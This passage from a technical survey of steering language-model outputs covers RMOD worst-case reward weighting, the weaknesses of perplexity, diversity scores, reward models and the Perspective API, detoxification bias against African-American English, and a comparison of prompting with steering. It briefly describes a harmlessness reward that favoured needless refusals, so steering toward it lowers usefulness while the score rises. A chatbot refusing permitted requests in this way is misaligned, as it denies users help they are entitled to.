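RMOD therefore reweights predicted rewards, not the logits of separately tuned models. It can't be applied directly to MOD, because a reward can be recovered from a tuned model only up to an unknown constant. These constants don't affect MOD, but they determine which objective counts as the worst served. Adding 1 to every value of the first reward in the example would lower its worst-case weight from 0.58 to about 0.11.

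The main test used Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's conversations, with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. The worst-case reward was 1.27 for RMOD and 1.12 for the same procedure with equal weights. MOD and rewarded soups did worse than equal-weight decoding at all six weightings tested, but unlike it, they didn't choose among 16 candidates. With GPT-4o as the judge, RMOD's advantage was small. The lower of its two scores beat that of the reference model 59.1 percent of the time, compared with 57.6 percent for equal weights. That is a difference of about 15 of the 1,024 prompts, which could be due to chance.

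In one example, a user asked the chatbot which part of its body was the ugliest. With equal weights, the answer scored 1.88 for harmlessness and −0.35 for helpfulness. RMOD's answer, which added advice about body image, scored 1.41 and 1.15.

In a test with five objectives, equal weights led to gains on the other four but poor safety. RMOD raised safety and lowered the other scores somewhat, a drop that Son and colleagues show in a graph and describe as small. When they left safety out, RMOD beat equal weights on all four remaining objectives. This is surprising because equal weights are meant to maximise the average. Errors in the value functions, or choosing one block at a time, may have lowered the equal-weight version's scores, so RMOD's gains may not all come from protecting the worst objective.

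Computing the weights added less than 5 percent to the generation time. Writing and scoring 16 candidates added far more, and RMOD took about ten times as long as the reference model. A model trained on 16,000 of RMOD's responses avoided this delay and still reached a worst-case reward of 1.00.

### Whose preferences should count?

Worst-case weights suit objectives whose scores should never fall too low, such as safety. They also suit a system with many users whose preferences the developer doesn't know. If each objective stands for what one group wants, the method protects a small group whose preferences would count for little in an average.

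That protection can lower everyone else's reward. Suppose 90 percent of users care only about the first reward in the example and 10 percent only about the second. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give the majority an average reward of 1.48 and the minority 0.66. Worst-case weights give both groups 1.09. The minority gains 0.43, but nine times as many people lose 0.38, and the average over all users falls from 1.40 to 1.09.

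Worst-case weights also don't reflect how much each objective matters. If humour is one of the objectives, a serious medical answer will score badly on it, and the method will shift weight towards humour. An objective that is hard to improve can hold back all the others. When Son and colleagues increased the number of objectives to ten, using values such as autonomy and compassion, RMOD still beat equal weights, but the worst-case reward fell for both. Whoever chooses the objectives therefore has a lot of influence, even though nobody sets the weights.

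When users state their own weights, they can decide that humour doesn't matter. Methods such as MOD can also use different weights for each request, so a majority and a minority can both get what they asked for. The conflict between users remains only when they share an output or a default setting.

Stated weights don't protect people outside the conversation, however. Someone who asks for help with arson may set the weight on safety to zero, even though the answer could harm the building's owner. It therefore seems reasonable to let users choose the balance between objectives that affect only themselves, such as humour and level of detail, but not let them lower safety below a minimum. The developer would have to enforce that minimum by checking the text itself, not just by setting a minimum weight, because the same weight can produce very different levels of safety on different prompts.

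## What does steering do to the quality of the text?

Most of the results so far rely on perplexity, counts of distinct words, toxicity classifiers or reward models to measure the quality of the text. The scores from all of these can improve while the text gets worse.

### Perplexity and variety

Perplexity is e raised to the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the scoring model gives each token. A sentence of four tokens with a probability of 0.1 each has a perplexity of 10. If a steered model writes that sentence five times in a row, the repeats are easy to predict, and the scoring model might give their tokens a probability of 0.9. The perplexity of the whole text then falls to 1.7. But in a 20-token passage with a perplexity of 10, replacing one word with a well-chosen rare word whose probability is one in a million raises the perplexity to 17.8.

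Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, found that repeated passages lower perplexity, that short texts tend to have higher perplexity than long ones, and that punctuation alone can change the score considerably. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) reports that perplexity did not match a separate measure of coherence when researchers altered a model's internal state, probably because much of the resulting text was repetitive. *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (2023) notes that grammatical, coherent text can have high perplexity because its wording is creative.

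Perplexity can still be informative. When Zhong and colleagues compared eight systems for controlling sentiment, perplexity ranked them in almost the same order as human ratings of fluency. Only two systems with nearly equal perplexities swapped places. But in the earlier test by Gu and colleagues, raters found GeDi more fluent than a method with much lower perplexity. A large gap in perplexity is therefore a reason to read the texts before judging which are more fluent.

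Variety scores divide the number of distinct words, or distinct sequences of two or three words, by the total number. "The dog sleeps on the sofa" and "dog the sofa on the sleeps" both have five distinct words out of six, and all their two-word sequences are distinct, so these scores can't distinguish the sentence from its scrambled version. In the comparison by Zhong and colleagues, DExperts and GeDi had the highest shares of distinct words and the lowest fluency ratings. Variety scores are useful for detecting repetition, but a high score may only mean that the text is incoherent.

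### Reward models as judges

A reward model's score S is the sum of the true quality of a response, R, and an error, e. Steering towards S with strength λ multiplies the probability of each response by exp(λS). By the same reasoning as for the objective weights, the average of any quantity changes with λ at a rate equal to that quantity's covariance with S.

If the errors e are independent of the quality R, the average score rises at the rate Var(R) + Var(e), but the average quality rises only at the rate Var(R). When the errors vary as much as the quality, half of the rise in score doesn't reflect better text. The effect on quality can be worse if the errors favour bad responses. For example, steering towards the harmlessness reward that gave high scores to needless refusals can make a chatbot less useful while its score goes up.

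Grading with a different reward model helps only if the two models make different mistakes. If both were trained on similar data, they may both give higher scores to long answers or refusals.

### A toxicity score that changes

Most toxicity results for GeDi, DExperts and model arithmetic come from the Perspective API, whose classifier Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has retrained repeatedly without announcing every update. In February 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the RealToxicityPrompts collection, whose published scores date from 2020. The number of prompts rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46 percent (the paper gives it as 49).

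Some of the changes corrected obvious mistakes. For example, the score for "Semen Padang Football Club is an Indonesian professional football club" fell from 0.87 to 0.01. The newer version may well be more accurate, but its scores aren't comparable with the old ones.

The same problem affected HELM, a public benchmark that had scored the toxicity of 37 language models at different times. One OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd place after rescoring, although its text had not changed. Papers on steering often copy the scores of older methods from earlier papers, which makes new methods look better than they are. For example, the published chance of a toxic continuation for DExperts was 0.128, but Deng and Raffel rescored the same texts and found 0.021. A new method that scored 0.10 on the later version would appear to beat the published score, even though it was nearly five times as likely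 as DExperts to produce a toxic continuation.

Using Perspective to grade models also risks circularity. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service. They argue that researchers used it to label and filter training data and to grade the resulting models, so a model that had learned Perspective's mistakes could score well because of them. They list DExperts among the methods trained on Perspective's labels, but human annotators labelled the comments used to train its toxicity models. Jigsaw, which developed Perspective, also published those comments, so DExperts and Perspective may still share some of the annotators' biases.

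Hartmann and colleagues also note that the service scores only the first 501 characters of a text. That covers the 20-token continuations in the DExperts tests, but the service would miss an insult at the end of a long answer.

According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will close after December 31, 2026. Jigsaw stopped accepting new usage requests after February 2026 and offers no help with moving to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which will preserve a fixed reference for those texts, but nobody will be able to score newly generated text with Perspective once it closes. They recommend human labels where possible, or openly available classifiers with fixed versions.

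### Text by and about minority groups

Two studies from 2021 examined the drawbacks of lowering toxicity scores. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) removed toxic documents from the training data of a 1.4-billion-parameter model, rejected toxic outputs with a separate classifier, and tried PPLM. They did not test any of the methods that combine logits.

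On non-toxic prompts, the chance that Perspective scored at least one of 25 continuations as toxic fell from 0.44 to 0.05 when the program rejected toxic outputs, and to 0.01 when the researchers also used the most heavily filtered training data. At least three people rated each of 300 continuations per set-up. They also found that toxicity had fallen, but after strong detoxification they considered most of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 harmless. Of the most heavily filtered model's texts that scored above 0.5, 30.2 percent contained the word "gay". Reducing the score further might therefore remove mentions of gay people instead of insults.

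The raters noticed little damage to the writing. Their scores for grammar, comprehensibility and consistency with the prompt changed by at most 4 percent. But judging short continuations for fluency would not reveal how filtering affected the model's predictions. The most heavily filtered model predicted ordinary web text only about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size, and its accuracy on LAMBADA fell from 50.1 to 34.9 percent. Its predictions worsened more for text about actresses than for text about male actors, and more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in what the paper calls White-aligned English.

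Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested GeDi, PPLM, output filtering and further training on non-toxic text, but not DExperts. The base model was GPT-2 Medium, and GeDi used GPT-2 Small as its guide. They used non-toxic tweets in African-American English and versions of the same tweets in White-aligned English, so only the dialect differed.

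This study measured perplexity by having the steered model score tweets written by people, whereas most of the studies above had another model score the steered text. A high value means that the steered model has trouble predicting the kind of language found in the tweets.

Unsteered GPT-2 had about three times the perplexity on African-American English that it had on White-aligned English, and this ratio grew to about 400 as Xu and colleagues increased GeDi's exponent ω. They set ω to only 0.3 for their main perplexity comparison because the default of 30 made the perplexities almost infinite. PPLM also raised perplexity unevenly, by a factor of 2.1 on the White-aligned tweets and 4.3 on non-toxic tweets with identity terms such as "gay" or "Muslim".

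In the human evaluation, the models continued the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect with 30 more tokens. Crowdworkers compared each result with a continuation from unsteered GPT-2. More than 80 percent found GeDi's text less relevant to the topic. Crowdworkers preferred GeDi's text for relevance only half as often when the prompts were in African-American English as when they were in White-aligned English. One of GeDi's continuations was "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u".

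Some of the loss probably occurred because the guide was trained on online comments while the test used tweets, but this doesn't easily explain the gap between dialects. Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to the training labels. Annotators who don't know African-American English often mistake it for toxic language, and abusive comments often target minorities, so words for those groups are common in the toxic examples. A guide trained on these labels learns to treat the dialect and these words as signs of toxicity.

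DExperts should have the same problem, since its expert and anti-expert were trained on the same kind of labelled comments. Training both on comments can't cancel the effect of a dialect being more common among the comments labelled toxic.

Perplexity can also understate the harm, as Welbl and colleagues prove for output filters. Suppose a filter accepts every text except those about women, of which it accepts only 1 percent. A text about women keeps at least a hundredth of its original probability, so its log-probability falls by at most 4.6. For a 100-token text, that is at most 0.046 per token, which would raise perplexity by less than 5 percent even though texts about women had almost disappeared from the output.

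### How text breaks down at high strength

A simple calculation shows how the attribute collapse described by Zhong and colleagues can set in suddenly as steering gets stronger. Suppose the base model gives an ordinary word a probability of 0.50 and a strongly positive word 0.02. The expert and anti-expert agree on the ordinary word, but the positive one is three times as probable under the expert. The odds of the positive word against the ordinary one are then

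(0.02/0.50) × 3^α

At α = 2 the odds of the positive word over the ordinary one are 0.36, so the ordinary word is still more likely. At α = 4 the odds are 3.24. The two words are equally likely at α = 2.9, slightly below the 3.2 that DExperts used for sentiment. If many positive words overtake ordinary ones at about the same α, a small increase in α can change the text from slightly enthusiastic to barely grammatical.

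Strong steering can make the text repetitive. A word like "wonderful" is much more likely under the expert than under the anti-expert in almost any positive text. Once steering is strong enough for such words to be chosen in most contexts, the program keeps choosing from the same short list. The text also drifts off topic, because words specific to the subject, such as "potato", are about equally likely under both models, so steering favors other words over them.

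Strong steering can also promote words only because the anti-expert assigns them low probability, as with "pangolins" in the model arithmetic example. Removing tokens that are implausible under the base model reduces this problem, but the remaining tokens can still include poor choices.

Steering too strongly can even weaken the attribute it is meant to produce. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) introduced SWAI, which replaces the expert and anti-expert with a table, based on word counts, of how characteristic each token is of, say, elementary-level text compared with harder text. At each step, SWAI takes the base model's most likely tokens and adds a fixed number, δ, to the logits of the most characteristic ones. Accuracy at matching a reading level peaked at δ = 1.5 and declined at higher values.

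### Is it better just to ask?

GPT-2 was poor at following instructions, so researchers had good reason to steer it from outside. With a model trained to follow instructions, they can instead ask for the style they want. *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era* (Ashok and Póczos, 2024) compared the two approaches on Mistral 7B. The study used 50 prompts for most tasks and one output per method, and three crowdworkers rated each output from 1 to 10. The table shows how well the text met the request. One of the researchers wrote the "human" texts.

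| Task | Unsteered | DExperts | Simple instruction | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding toxicity | 6.48 | 7.22 | 7.86 | 7.92 |
| Positive sentiment | 7.26 | 7.39 | 8.11 | 8.04 |
| World news as the topic | 6.79 | 7.20 | 7.89 | 7.84 |
| Sensational style | 7.08 | 6.91 | 7.20 | 7.24 |
| Exciting story | 6.76 | 6.84 | 7.53 | 7.44 |

(In the first two rows, the unsteered and DExperts results come from the version of Mistral without instruction training. All the other model results come from the instruction-tuned version.)

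The instruction was a single, unrefined sentence, and it did better than DExperts on every task. Its text was also more fluent, with ratings of 7.44 to 7.72 against 6.40 to 7.15 for DExperts. The ratings typically varied by 0.3 to 0.5 points, so the small difference for sensational style means little, but the other differences are less likely to be due to chance. FUDGE did better than DExperts on four of the five tasks but worse than the instruction on all of them.

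Instructions worked poorly when the task involved counting. When asked for exactly five words, the model complied only 12 percent of the time. It complied 92 percent of the time when asked for exactly two sentences, while NeuroLogic, a decoding method that generates a likely continuation for each candidate token before choosing one, succeeded every time. Control during decoding may therefore be more useful for requirements that a program can check than for style.

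Classifier-free guidance combines steering with an instruction, which Ashok and Póczos did not do, and it helped a chatbot follow style instructions. So steering may still be useful for strengthening an instruction, even if it is a poor replacement for one.

Prompting does much worse on models without instruction training. An and colleagues tested it on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, trying to produce text at one of three levels of politeness or reading difficulty, with GPT-4o as the judge.

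| Method | Correct politeness (%) | Perplexity | Correct reading level (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 56.7 | 18.58 | 37.1 | 11.99 |
| GeDi | 22.1 | 51.97 | 39.0 | 11.88 |
| DExperts | 68.8 | 15.62 | 35.1 | 13.12 |
| SWAI | 77.2 | 25.92 | 84.5 | 8.88 |

DExperts beat prompting on politeness and had lower perplexity. Its reading-level result looks like a failed set-up, because the detailed scores are what we would expect if GPT-4o had put every DExperts text at the same level. SWAI's large lead on reading level is therefore weak evidence that word counts generally work better than experts. Zhong and colleagues left DExperts out of their topic test because they thought it could not handle more than two classes.

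*UniDetox* (2025) includes a similar comparison for toxicity on OPT-6.7B, Falcon-7B and LLaMA2-7B. A safety instruction had a limited effect on OPT, failed on the other two models and made the text much less varied. DExperts' results differed considerably between models. UniDetox, which trains each model on text generated for the purpose, reduced toxicity the most on all three. UniDetox is the paper's own method, but the result still suggests that retraining a model of this size is now a practical alternative to steering it.

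### Activation steering and reasoning

Activation steering changes a model's internal state while it writes, often by adding the average difference between its states on two contrasting sets of examples. It doesn't require running a second model. In one test in *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), the best version matched requested traits better than prompting did on all three models. A simpler version couldn't reproduce every kind of instruction in IFEval, which tests requirements that a program can check.

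Steering has mixed effects on reasoning. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) applied it to syllogisms, where a model has to judge whether a conclusion follows from the premises, even if the conclusion sounds unbelievable. Fine-tuning generally scored about the same as steering or slightly better on Qwen and Gemma models, but steering scored higher on Mistral 7B. Models asked to reason step by step scored between 12 and 64 percent lower than steered models.

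In *Reproducing and Stress-Testing Two Approaches to LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026), every version of activation steering made both Qwen3 and Llama 2 worse at identifying fallacies. One version was meant to intervene only when necessary but intervened on 98 percent of tokens, because its reference examples were short conclusions that didn't resemble the task's text. When the examples and the task came from the same kind of text, removing the model's tendency to favour believable conclusions raised Qwen3's score to 100 percent.

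We can't assume that logit steering would affect reasoning in the same way. The evidence for logit steering comes mostly from the experiments in earlier sections, and it is mixed. Proxy-tuning made open-ended answers more truthful, but strong classifier-free guidance hurt performance in mathematics, and near-equal weights on three Tülu models hurt performance in programming.

Few tests compare logit steering with prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering on the same current instruction-following model, and even fewer also measure reasoning and factual accuracy. Ashok and Póczos come closest to such a comparison for style, but they tested neither reasoning nor factual accuracy, and their models date from 2023. Today's models follow instructions much better, so steering probably helps less with ordinary requests about tone.
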